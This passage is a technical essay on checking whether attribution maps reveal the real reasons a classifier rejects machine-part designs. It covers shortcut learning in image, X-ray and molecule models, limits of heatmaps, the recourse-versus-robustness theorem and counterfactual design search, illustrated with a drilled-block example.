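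The Iowa State group could easily adapt the experiment with digits and shapes, because its program generates and labels the parts. It could train one network to reject holes that are too deep and another to reject holes too close to an edge, then give both networks a block with one hole of each kind. The first network's map should highlight the deep hole, and the second network's map should highlight the hole near the edge. If both maps highlight both holes, the attribution method is mostly highlighting holes regardless of what each network learned to reject.

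A designer who can't retrain the classifier can still run a smaller test by comparing the rejection maps from before and after a fault is fixed. Reducing hole B's depth from 3.0 to 2.4 inches lowers its ratio to 4.8, which is within the limit, but leaves the hole prominent. With the uncapped score from the worked example, the hole's attribution under integrated gradients drops from 1 to 0. If a real classifier accepts the shallower hole but the rejection map is just as bright there, the brightness is a poor guide to the fault. The two maps need the same colour scale.

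## Rejections made for the wrong reason

Even a faithful map misleads a designer if the classifier rejected the design for something that isn't a fault. If nearly all of a firm's rejected blocks came from one office, which engraves a part number on everything it draws, a classifier trained on the firm's records could learn to reject engraved blocks. If the two-hole block has an engraving, a faithful map would then mark the engraving instead of hole B. An engineer auditing the classifier needs that information, but a designer who trusts the verdict would delete the part number and get the block accepted with hole B unchanged.

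### How a classifier learns the wrong reason

The engraving is a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but is not the design fault. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he couldn't see them. Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because the test designs usually come from the same records as the training designs, so the shortcuts work on them too.

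A classifier can also learn the wrong reason from its labels. If it is trained on people's decisions, such as the expert ratings that Schönhof's group used, it learns their habits along with their knowledge. Suppose a reviewer rejected every hole narrower than 0.2 inch because the shop had no thin drills at the time. The classifier will keep rejecting such holes after the shop has bought the drills. This error is harder to catch than the engraving because a map that marks a thin hole looks sensible, and if the same reviewer labelled the test designs, the classifier's accuracy improves the more closely it copies him.

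People also influence which designs get into the data. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) point out in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* that expert chemists choose which molecules to test, so the tested molecules are not a random sample. Experienced designers probably draw few holes ten times as deep as they are wide, so a firm's archive may have few examples of that fault, and those few may share some irrelevant feature.

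A classifier may also reject a design because it is unlike anything in the training data. The Iowa State network often rejected good parts with unfamiliar shapes for this reason. A faithful map of such a rejection might mark the unfamiliar features, even if they are easy to make.

### A source tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses accurately.

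Layer-wise relevance propagation produced different maps for two image classifiers, one of them a neural network. The neural network's map marked the horse and rider, but for some pictures the other classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a tag that named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The tags had gone unnoticed even though the picture collection was widely used.

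The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but barely affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Clark and colleagues found that maps highlight watermarks whether or not the watermarks were informative in training, so these edits are better evidence than the map.

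Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software that sorts similar maps into groups for a person to inspect. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, it found four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding scenery.

The same software found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound model. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, the strips that software adds to make a picture square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, because the edges of the photographs showed sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. Design classifiers also receive by-products of software, such as the empty margin around a part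 in its voxel grid, and an engineer might not think to check them.

### Markers on chest X-rays

Early in the Covid pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on. The 408 positive X-rays came from publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly (worst-case confounding), so a network could do well by recognising where an X-ray came from.

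The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the first collection, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. The labels might have explained the drop, because the Spanish ones came from laboratory tests and some infected patients may have had no visible signs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

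The researchers computed maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the image corners, the diaphragm or the laterality markers (letters that show the patient's left or right side). To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of Covid rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one.

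Any pasted patch makes an image slightly strange, so they repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more. This control makes the result much more convincing than the edit alone.

Testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so a network that used these as clues could keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason a review a year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models of this kind.

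A few maps might not have revealed the problem, and a designer with one rejected part has only one map. Joseph Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system can appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many. The audit covered hundreds of models and thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

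### Where, but not which property

The maps also often marked the patients' shoulders. From the maps alone, a viewer couldn't tell whether the networks responded to the bones, the brightness of the area or its position. The researchers noticed that the shoulders were at the top edge of the positive X-rays and slightly lower in the negative ones. They moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, and the predicted odds of Covid rose about 700-fold. The map marked the shoulders only after the move. Position was therefore at least part of the reason, but the researchers had to compare the two collections and edit an X-ray to establish that.

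A hole in a machine part presents the same difficulty. Suppose hole B is 0.8 inch from the block's right face, and three classifiers reject the block for different reasons. All three have faithful maps that mark hole B and leave hole A dark. The table shows whether each classifier still rejects the block after each of three separate edits to hole B.

| What the classifier rejects | Widened to 0.75 inch | Reduced to 2.4 inches deep and 0.4 inch wide | Moved half an inch to the left |
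|---|---|---|---|
| A hole deeper than five times its diameter | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| A hole deeper than 2.5 inches | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| A hole within an inch of the right face | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

Only the first classifier has learned the drilling rule. The second would accept a hole 2.4 inches deep and 0.3 inch wide, which has a depth-to-width ratio of 8. The third would accept a hole with the same dimensions as hole B anywhere else in the block. An engineer who saw the faulty hole marked on each map could easily approve all three classifiers. He could tell them apart with a few edits to the design, if he thought of the right properties to change.

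Some shortcuts have no location. A blurred image is blurred everywhere, so there is no particular region for a heatmap to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked whether networks could separate positive from negative X-rays by a single property, such as sharpness. In one widely available Covid collection, the classes differed in both sharpness and contrast. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither problem. Something similar could happen with machine parts if the faulty designs in an archive went through a different conversion program and came out with rougher surfaces.

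### Accurate networks with the wrong binding rule

McCloskey and colleagues studied networks that predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein, which is useful in the search for drugs. For real proteins, it is often unclear which atoms are responsible for binding, so the researchers invented 16 rules, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl group", and used them to label molecules from a public database. They balanced the data by including 1,200 molecules for every combination of groups present and absent.

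They trained two types of network on each rule and computed integrated gradients for every atom. They scored the attributions by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that an atom in the rule's groups ranks above an atom outside them. A perfect score is 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5. For groups that must be absent, they reversed the signs of the attributions before scoring. The network's own AUC is the chance that it ranks a binding molecule above a non-binding one. The table gives some results for one type of network. The last row is a separate test with molecules collected for a real protein, ADRB2.

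| Rule for binding | AUC of the network | AUC of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Benzene ring and a carbon chain with a charged nitrogen (ADRB2) | 1.0 | 0.11 |

A low score in the last column could mean that the attributions were wrong or that the network had learned the wrong rule. To find out which, the researchers edited molecules whose attributions looked misplaced. One molecule satisfied the amine, ether and phenyl rule, and the network gave it a 97% probability of binding. A small edit, which included adding a carbon next to the amine, reduced this to 20%, although the molecule still satisfied the rule. The researchers found at least one such edit for every rule without a high attribution score.

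The attributions therefore revealed something that nearly perfect test results had hidden. The evidence would be stronger with a control like the random patches in the X-ray study. McCloskey and colleagues don't report how many edits failed, or whether edits to unmarked atoms would have fooled the networks just as often.

In the ADRB2 test, the labels came from a hypothesized rule for how molecules bind to the protein. The maps consistently marked only the charged nitrogen group. The rule involves nine atoms. If the nitrogen ranked above every atom outside the rule and the other eight ranked below them all, the score would be 1/9, or 0.11. An edited molecule that broke the rule still got a 99.5% probability of binding. Presumably the nitrogen group alone distinguished the two classes in this collection, so the network could separate them without learning about the ring.

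A manufacturer could use this test by labelling its archive of designs with a rule it already knows, such as the limit on hole depth, training a network on those labels and checking whether the maps mark the holes that break the rule. If they don't, and edits to the designs confirm that the network is at fault, a network trained on the same archive is unlikely to learn an unwritten rule reliably.

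Attributions can also expose an error when the correct answer isn't known. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical attributions despite having different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

Later results on molecules are more favourable. *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022) used negative examples that experiments had confirmed didn't bind, and its attributions agreed with experts' judgement. In *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, four attribution methods often marked the same atoms, which tended to be the ones touching the protein.

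An atom's contact with the protein doesn't prove that the network used that contact. According to *A Small Step Toward Generalizability*, many networks separate binding from non-binding molecules by the molecule alone. If the same chemical groups usually do the binding, such a network could still give high attributions to the atoms that touch the protein.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

In most of these successes, the researchers knew what a sensible answer looked like. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps help someone who has no particular shortcut in mind, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

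They counted a network as having learned the shortcut if adding the shortcut to images of other classes changed the network's prediction to the chosen class more than 85% of the time. For a clean network, this had to happen less than 10% of the time. They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays and two of the four attribution methods.

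| Maps compared | Tag, gradient | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, gradient | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map and an ideal map of the shortcut | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Shortcut and clean networks, images with the shortcut | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Shortcut and clean networks, images without the shortcut | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The first row shows that the maps marked a visible tag fairly well but failed on the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was. The second row shows that the maps can produce false alarms, because maps from clean networks looked moderately similar on the same images and often marked the tag too.

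The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the shortcut and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. The gradient's score doesn't clearly support that conclusion, since 0.37 is weak similarity by their own scale. However, the maps of two clean networks might differ just as much, and the published scores don't include that comparison.

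They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Half the conditions came with a warning about possible shortcuts. Without a warning, the median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 among people who saw only the verdicts. The maps may have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. The medians were the same with a warning.

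Only the group that had the warning and a TCAV explanation clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as "stripes". But a user must define each concept with example images, so TCAV can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the similarity scores are very hard to interpret. In their example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 when compared with an ideal map. They instead trained a second classifier to tell from a map whether the network being explained had learned a shortcut. For each type of shortcut, they used 100 networks that had learned it and 100 that hadn't, and tested the second classifier on networks it hadn't encountered.

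The second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on simple flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on images of three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it succeeded even with images that didn't contain the shortcut, where people could see nothing unusual in the maps. So the maps contain more information than people can read from them. But this doesn't solve the problem of unknown shortcuts, because the second classifier had learned from networks with the same planted shortcut, and a firm that could prepare such examples would already know what to look for.

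Sometimes a classifier's verdict depends on something missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures. Grad-CAM couldn't mark the patch in a misclassified picture that didn't have one. Similarly, a classifier trained on an archive where every accepted design carried an approval stamp might reject new designs for lacking one. The map would have no stamp to highlight, and only the training data would show the cause.

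A single map is also evidence about only one image, so it can't establish a general claim about the classifier. *ExSum* (2022) notes that when people say a model relies on a watermark, they mean that it will do so on any image that has one.

### Newer ways of searching for shortcuts

Recent methods combine many maps or look for recurring concepts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one that predicts an attribute suspected of being a shortcut, such as a patient's sex. The software divides the images into regions and ranks them by their typical attribution in each network. If the audited network's ranking resembles the sex-predicting network's more closely than the balanced network would lead one to expect, the audited network may be using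 sex as a shortcut.

This works even for clues that people can't see, but someone has to suspect the attribute and have recorded it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), which groups maps to separate several shortcuts, also starts from known attributes. A manufacturer could test whether its classifier depends on which office drew a part. Ranking regions suits faces and chest X-rays because these images line up from one to the next. Machine parts mostly don't, so the regions would have to be features such as holes and ribs.

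*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for shortcuts without being given the suspected attribute. It breaks down a network's internal activations into a small number of recurring concepts. For each misclassified image, it computes a change to the activations that would help correct the verdict, and records which concepts the change adds or removes. If a classifier rejects designs because of a shortcut, correcting a false rejection should remove that shortcut, and correcting the acceptance of a faulty design should add it.

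On photographs of birds whose backgrounds nearly always matched the species in training, the highest-scoring concepts were mostly background. On portraits where hair colour was linked to gender, the suspicious concepts were only slightly more related to gender than the others (average correlations of 0.16 and 0.12). Suppressing them still raised accuracy for the group classified least accurately by up to 10.4 percentage points, compared with up to 17.9 for the birds. The method had apparently found something harmful in the portraits without showing that it was gender. The method also assumes the labels are correct, so it couldn't detect a reviewer's outdated dislike of thin holes.

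The results for sound are also encouraging. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for concepts that recur across the explanations for many recordings. Its software clearly described three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned, identified the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), attributions to concepts tracked a network's growing reliance on a planted shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two collections of photographs. Both tests used planted shortcuts, so it is less clear how well the methods would find one that entered a firm's archive by accident.

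### Fragile maps and deliberate deception

Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies showing that explanations of this kind are fragile and easy to manipulate. A change to the input that is too small to notice can alter the map a great deal. Kiourti's group traced part of this instability to the networks themselves, but it is still a problem for a designer who has to act on the map. One precaution is to export the same part twice with slightly different settings and check that the maps agree.

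Manipulation is a more serious problem for an audit, because the owner of a biased model can make its explanations hide the bias. If a vendor's maps show no shortcuts, that is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier uses none. The buyer can learn more by comparing the classifier's verdicts on pairs of its own designs that differ only in a suspected feature, such as the same block with and without an engraved part number.

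## From a highlighted region to a repaired design

Suppose a classifier has learned the drilling rules and rejects the two-hole block because of hole B, and its attribution map marks only hole B. The designer still has to work out which property of the hole to change, in which direction and by how much. The changed part must also remain fit for its job, and the classifier has no information about what the hole is for.

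### Three repairs for one hole

Hole B is 3.0 inches deep and 0.5 inch wide. Under the rules that Ghadai and colleagues use, it passes if it is shallower than 2.5 inches or wider than 0.6 inch. It also passes if it goes all the way through the 4.0-inch block, because the limit on the ratio of depth to width is then 10 instead of 5.

| Repair | Depth and diameter (inches) | Ratio | Limit | Unusable if, for example |
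|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallower hole | 2.4 and 0.5 | 4.8 | 5 | a bolt needs the full depth |
| Wider hole | 3.0 and 0.65 | 4.6 | 5 | a half-inch pin has to fit tightly |
| Through hole | 4.0 and 0.5 | 8 | 10 | the far face has to hold back oil |

A bright patch over hole B is equally consistent with all three repairs. Attributions for depth and diameter come closer to specifying a repair. In the earlier example with depth and diameter as separate inputs, the gradient of the score $\max(0, D/d - 5)$ was 2 per inch of depth and −12 per inch of diameter, so making the hole shallower or wider would lower the score.

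The gradient is less reliable for deciding how much to change each dimension. If the designer divides the score of 1 by the slope for depth, he gets 1/2 = 0.5 inch, which is right. For the diameter, he gets 1/12 = 0.083 inch. The hole would then be 0.583 inch wide, with a ratio of 5.14, and would still fail. He needs to widen it by just over 0.1 inch, because the ratio falls more slowly as the hole gets wider.

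The gradient for depth also points away from the through hole. Deepening hole B to 3.5 inches raises the score from 1 to 2. Past 3.75 inches, the metal beneath the hole also becomes too thin. At 4.0 inches the drill comes out of the other side and the hole passes. A designer who deepened the hole in small steps would see the score rise the whole way and would probably turn back. Even a designer who tried the through hole might miss this repair, because a classifier that had learned only the formula above, without the separate limit for through holes, would give the finished hole a score of 3.

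### The edit test

The designer can test a repair by changing the marked feature in the CAD program, exporting the part and running the classifier again. He then runs a rule check or simulation on the same file. The classifier's new score helps him judge whether the map marked a feature that affected the decision, but he needs the rule check or simulation to judge whether the repair worked. He should run the same check on the original design too, because if it passes, the rejection was false and there is nothing to repair. A simulation too slow to screen thousands of designs is usually fast enough for two or three.

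The classifier that rejects any block with more than 4.5 inches of total hole depth can produce all four combinations of results. The original block has a total of 5.0 inches.

| Edit | Total depth (inches) | Classifier | Rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten hole B to 2.4 inches | 4.4 | Accepts | Passes |
| Fill in hole A | 3.0 | Accepts | Fails |
| Widen hole B to 0.65 inch | 5.0 | Rejects | Passes |
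| Shorten hole B to 2.7 inches | 4.7 | Rejects | Fails |

Shortening hole B to 2.4 inches actually repairs the design and confirms that the hole was a cause of the classifier's rejection. It doesn't show that the classifier uses the right property, because this classifier accepts the change without ever having learned the ratio. An engineer who has to approve the classifier therefore needs to test more edits than a designer who only needs a working part.

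Filling in hole A makes the classifier accept the design but leaves hole B faulty, so the designer should undo the change. A map that marked hole A would still accurately show what led the classifier to reject the design, even though the classifier is wrong about drilling.

Widening hole B removes the fault, but the classifier still rejects the block, which is now a false rejection. Either the classifier responds to some other property of the hole, as it does here, or the map has marked the wrong place. Filling in the hole completely helps to tell which. If the score still doesn't change, the classifier probably wasn't using the hole, unless another cause is enough by itself to keep the score high.

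Shortening hole B to 2.7 inches gives the result that is hardest to interpret. The designer has changed the right property of the right hole in the right direction, but not by enough, so the verdict stays the same. It would also stay the same if the map had highlighted the wrong region or if the block had a second fault. The score helps here, because it falls from 0.5 to 0.2. It also helps if the rule check lists every broken rule separately, because removing a real fault may barely change the score. This happened when Deylami and colleagues moved the pocket in their block.

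A change of the same size to an unmarked feature is a useful control, like the random patches in the chest X-ray study. Here, shortening hole A by 0.6 inch also reduces the total to 4.4 inches and gets the block accepted, so hole B isn't the only cause of the model's rejection.

Blanking pixels in a deletion test can make an input unlike anything in the training data. Redrawing the part mostly avoids this, because the CAD program produces a closed solid and the export computes a new grid from it. If someone instead overwrote the bottom 0.6 inch of hole B directly in the input of the Iowa State network, the air would become metal but the old surface normals would stay, so the grid would contain the walls of a hole inside solid material. Redrawing also lets the designer change one dimension of the hole at a time, while blanking can only remove the hole or a piece of it.

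The redrawn part isn't a perfect test either. A shallower hole leaves more metal beneath it and makes the block heavier, and the classifier might be responding to either change. A large enough edit can also take the part outside the range of the training data.

Whether a design passes depends on the rules in the check. *CADEngBench* (2026), which tests AI models that write CAD programs, allows holes up to eight times as deep as they are wide, so hole B would pass without repair. It presents its limits as general screens, not as certification that a workshop can make the part. Its editing tasks also require certain features outside the requested change to stay the same, and a designer could usefully add this requirement to the edit test. For a fault with no written rule, such as a part that a robot can't grip, the last step needs an expert or a trial run.

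Deylami's group machined the final version of their block without defects. This is better evidence of a repair than any score, though it comes from one part.

### Useful advice and steady advice

A designer wants an attribution to point towards a change that gets the part accepted, and not to change abruptly when the part changes slightly. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some classifiers no attribution method can do both.

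Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's output for design $x$, with the sign chosen so that 0 or more means acceptance. Suppose the designer can move at most a distance $\delta$ from $x$, and let $C(x)$ be the set of designs he could change it into, ignoring distance. The accepted designs within his reach are

$$T(x) = \{\, y \in C(x) : \|x - y\| \le \delta,\; f(y) \ge 0 \,\}$$

An attribution method $\varphi$ is recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

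$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and } y \in T(x)$$

This requirement is lenient because the attribution only has to point towards some accepted design within reach. The attribution's length doesn't matter, and it can be anything when no accepted design is within reach. The method is robust if $\varphi(x)$ is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the design makes only a small change in the attribution.

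The theorem is that for every distance $\delta$ above zero, there is a continuous $f$ for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust. It also holds for goals other than acceptance, such as raising a score by a fixed amount, as long as the benefit depends only on the scores before and after. Unlike Bilodeau et al.'s impossibility theorem, it doesn't assume that attributions are complete or linear.

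For example, suppose the designer can change the depth of a half-inch hole in the 4.0-inch block by at most 1.2 inches and can't change its width.

| Present depth (inches) | Can he make it shallower than 2.5? | Can he drill it through? | Attribution for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 2.8 | Yes | No | Negative |
| 2.8 to 3.7 | Yes | Yes | Negative or positive |
| 3.7 to 4.0 | No | Yes | Positive |

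The attribution has to be negative for a hole 2.6 inches deep and positive for one 3.8 inches deep. If it changes continuously with depth, it must be zero somewhere between them. But a zero attribution gives no direction, even though every hole in that range has at least one repair within reach. A recourse-sensitive attribution therefore cannot change continuously with depth.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a score of $x^2$, which a user at 0 can raise by moving in either direction. They also identify exactly which functions of a single feature cause the conflict. Their result covers functions with sudden jumps, such as the change of limit when a hole breaks through.

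The conflict also arises only if the designer can change the depth by at least 0.75 inch but less than 1.5 inches. If he can change it by less than 0.75 inch, some holes in the middle can't be repaired, so the attribution can pass through zero there. If he can change it by 1.5 inches or more, he can make any rejected hole shallow enough, so a negative attribution is always right.

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are always continuous, so there must be classifiers for which they give bad directions. For example, suppose the score is bell-shaped and the user wants to lower it. If the baseline is at the peak, integrated gradients is negative everywhere else, so a user far to the right of the peak who follows it would move back over it.

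The researchers also built a small test from the third author's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. Their classifier accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. For one rejected picture, every map was flat. Most methods gave every pixel an attribution of zero or nearly zero, and a version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive value. Brightening the whole picture doesn't change the contrast, and none of the maps showed that darkening the background would have worked. The test used 53 simple pictures made from one icon, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

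Choosing the nearest accepted design has the opposite weakness. It always gives a working direction if one is within reach, but that direction can change abruptly between nearly identical designs. For example, it would shorten a hole 3.24 inches deep but drill one 3.26 inches deep all the way through. Fokkema and colleagues think a working direction should take priority, and that seems right for a designer, because an abrupt change between two good repairs does no harm if the designer knows about both.

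They suggest giving the user a set of directions instead of one. Holes 3.24 and 3.26 inches deep would both get the same set, which is to make the hole shallower or drill it through. They also suggest describing the change in more abstract terms. An attribution could point towards lowering the ratio as a fraction of its limit. This fraction is 6/5 = 1.2 for hole B and 8/10 = 0.8 for the through hole. Lowering it is right for every rejected hole, but the designer has to work out how to do so.

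The conflict also disappears if the accepted designs form a convex region, where a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. The nearest accepted design then shifts gradually as the rejected one changes. With only blind holes, the ratio rule produces a convex region, because the accepted designs all lie on one side of a straight line on a graph of depth against diameter. Including through holes brings the conflict back because they add a separate accepted region.

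### Counterfactuals for design

A counterfactual is a changed version of the design that the classifier would accept. Comparing it with the original shows what a heatmap doesn't, namely which property changed, in which direction and by how much. Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and Ahmed (2023) adapted the idea to engineering in Multi-objective Counterfactuals for Design (*MCD*).

Their software searches for a changed design $x$ that stays close to the original $q$. It measures closeness in $n$ features by

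$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|x_i - q_i|}{R_i}$$

where $R_i$ is the range of feature $i$ in a set of known designs. A change of category, such as steel to aluminium, counts as 1. The search also tries to change few features and to stay near the known designs, which it measures by the average distance to the closest of them. The user can add other goals, such as low weight. Hard constraints set the required performance, limit each dimension to a range, and lock the features that the designer can't change.

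In the Iowa State training data, depths range over 4.5 inches and diameters over 0.9 inch. With only these two features, making hole B half an inch shallower has a distance of (0.5/4.5)/2 = 0.056, and making it a tenth of an inch wider has the same distance, (0.1/0.9)/2 = 0.056. Drilling through is twice as far, at 0.11. The measure does not favor either of the first two repairs, but a designer who needs a half-inch hole can lock the diameter.

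The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a large group of designs, combines and alters them at random, and carries the best ones forward. It needs no gradients, so it could find the through hole that the gradient points away from. The designer can change how much closeness and the other goals matter without running the search again.

Regenwetter and colleagues tried it on a steel bicycle frame with one tube that was too thin. The frame weighs 4.26 kg and has a safety factor of 1.24. A safety factor below 1 means the frame isn't strong enough for the load. The table shows averages for the three frames they selected for each request.

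| Request | Mass | Safety factor | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 kg | 2.0 kg | 0.52 | The thin tube is as thin as before |
| Under 3 kg, safety factor at least 1.5 | 2.3 kg | 1.8 | Aluminium or titanium replaces steel |
| The same, in steel | 2.7 kg | 1.9 | The thin tube is at least four times as thick |

The light frames in the top row satisfy the request but would be dangerous to ride. The frames in the middle row are strong but probably too expensive. Each time, the designer had to notice the problem and add a requirement, because a counterfactual search preserves a part's function only as far as someone has specified it.

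Staying close to known designs can help a new design meet some requirements that nobody wrote down. The researchers ran the counterfactual search without its geometric checks and applied the checks afterwards. 35% of the resulting bicycles passed every check, compared with 15% for an ordinary optimiser, whose bicycles had problems such as pedals that obstructed the front wheel. The improvement is useful, but nearly two thirds of the counterfactual designs still failed at least one check.

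The changes can also be large. One example set six demanding requirements, which none of about 4,500 existing designs met, and even the counterfactuals with few changes altered about half of the parameters. That search evaluated 15,000 designs in 375 seconds, using formulas and trained predictors. Sun's group reports that simulating a chip clip takes 3.8 seconds, and at that rate 15,000 simulations would take about 16 hours. This is a good reason to search with a fast model and simulate only the few designs that the designer might use.

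### Satisfying the classifier and not the world

The safety factors in the bicycle study are predictions from a model trained on simulations, and Regenwetter and colleagues report no new simulations of the changed frames. A search selects designs with good predictions, so it can also select designs whose performance the model overestimates.

For the classifier that adds up hole depths, making hole A or hole B half an inch shallower gives equally close counterfactuals, but only the change to hole B can repair the part.

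*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns that even a realistic-looking change can be an adversarial example, meaning one that exploits a quirk of the classifier. The smallest change that reverses the verdict is especially risky. In a drilled part, it also leaves no margin for error. A hole 2.49 inches deep has a ratio of 4.98, but drilling 0.02 inch too far raises the ratio to 5.02.

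The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) advises restricting the search to designs that obey physical laws and manufacturing constraints. This would rule out sealed cavities and impossible tools, but not a shallower hole A, which is easy to make and doesn't improve hole B.

Acting on such advice can make a classifier less useful. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) calls advice harmful if the classifier makes more errors after people follow it than before. Suppose a classifier correctly rejects 100 faulty designs, and every designer then changes his design until the classifier accepts it. If only 40 of the changes remove the fault, the classifier now passes 60 faulty designs to the workshop, and the advice is harmful by this definition. But the definition counts only the classifier's errors, so the 40 parts that the workshop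 can now make do not offset the 60 errors.

König and colleagues propose giving advice that aims at real improvement, then adjusting later decisions to reflect that improvement. This requires knowing what causes the real condition, which is hard to establish for a disease, but a designer can often get much of that knowledge from a rule or a simulator.

### Attributions on dimensions a designer can edit

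Deylami's group computed SHAP values for named dimensions of their block. The values narrowed the options for each of the four changes, but the engineers still had to choose. For example, they reduced the hole's depth because its diameter was a requirement. The values also didn't give the size of a change, which may be why the corner radius took two attempts.

Named dimensions can include properties that a voxel map can't show. Deylami and colleagues give their classifier the tolerance on each dimension, which is how far the finished part may differ from the drawing. Among the tolerances for drilled blocks, the upper limit on hole depth had the most influence. Suppose hole B is 2.45 inches deep and its tolerance allows up to another 0.1 inch. At 2.55 inches it would break the ratio rule, and the designer could fix this by tightening the tolerance without changing the shape.

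The feature graphs of Indupally and colleagues would work for more complicated parts, because software can turn such a graph back into an editable CAD model. But the network's stress predictions are off by about 9% on average. If a thicker rib lowers the predicted stress by 5%, the improvement is smaller than the average error, although the errors for two nearly identical frames may partly cancel. Indupally and colleagues also warn that gradients can mislead on designs unlike the training data, and a series of edits may produce such a design. The new prediction therefore doesn't replace a simulation of the final frame.

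### Systems that propose or make the repair

Several systems from 2026 use language models to repair designs. The best-tested ones start from a rule checker's report or a simulation rather than an attribution map, so their results are evidence about repairing faults that software has already found. The quality of that evidence varies a good deal.

*LLM4CAD-Editor* (2026) trains a language model to edit CAD models in response to requests such as "improve manufacturability". In one illustrated example, the language model hollows out a solid component to save weight while keeping its outer shape. The pictures show that it can turn a vague request into a specific edit, but they don't show whether a workshop could make the result.

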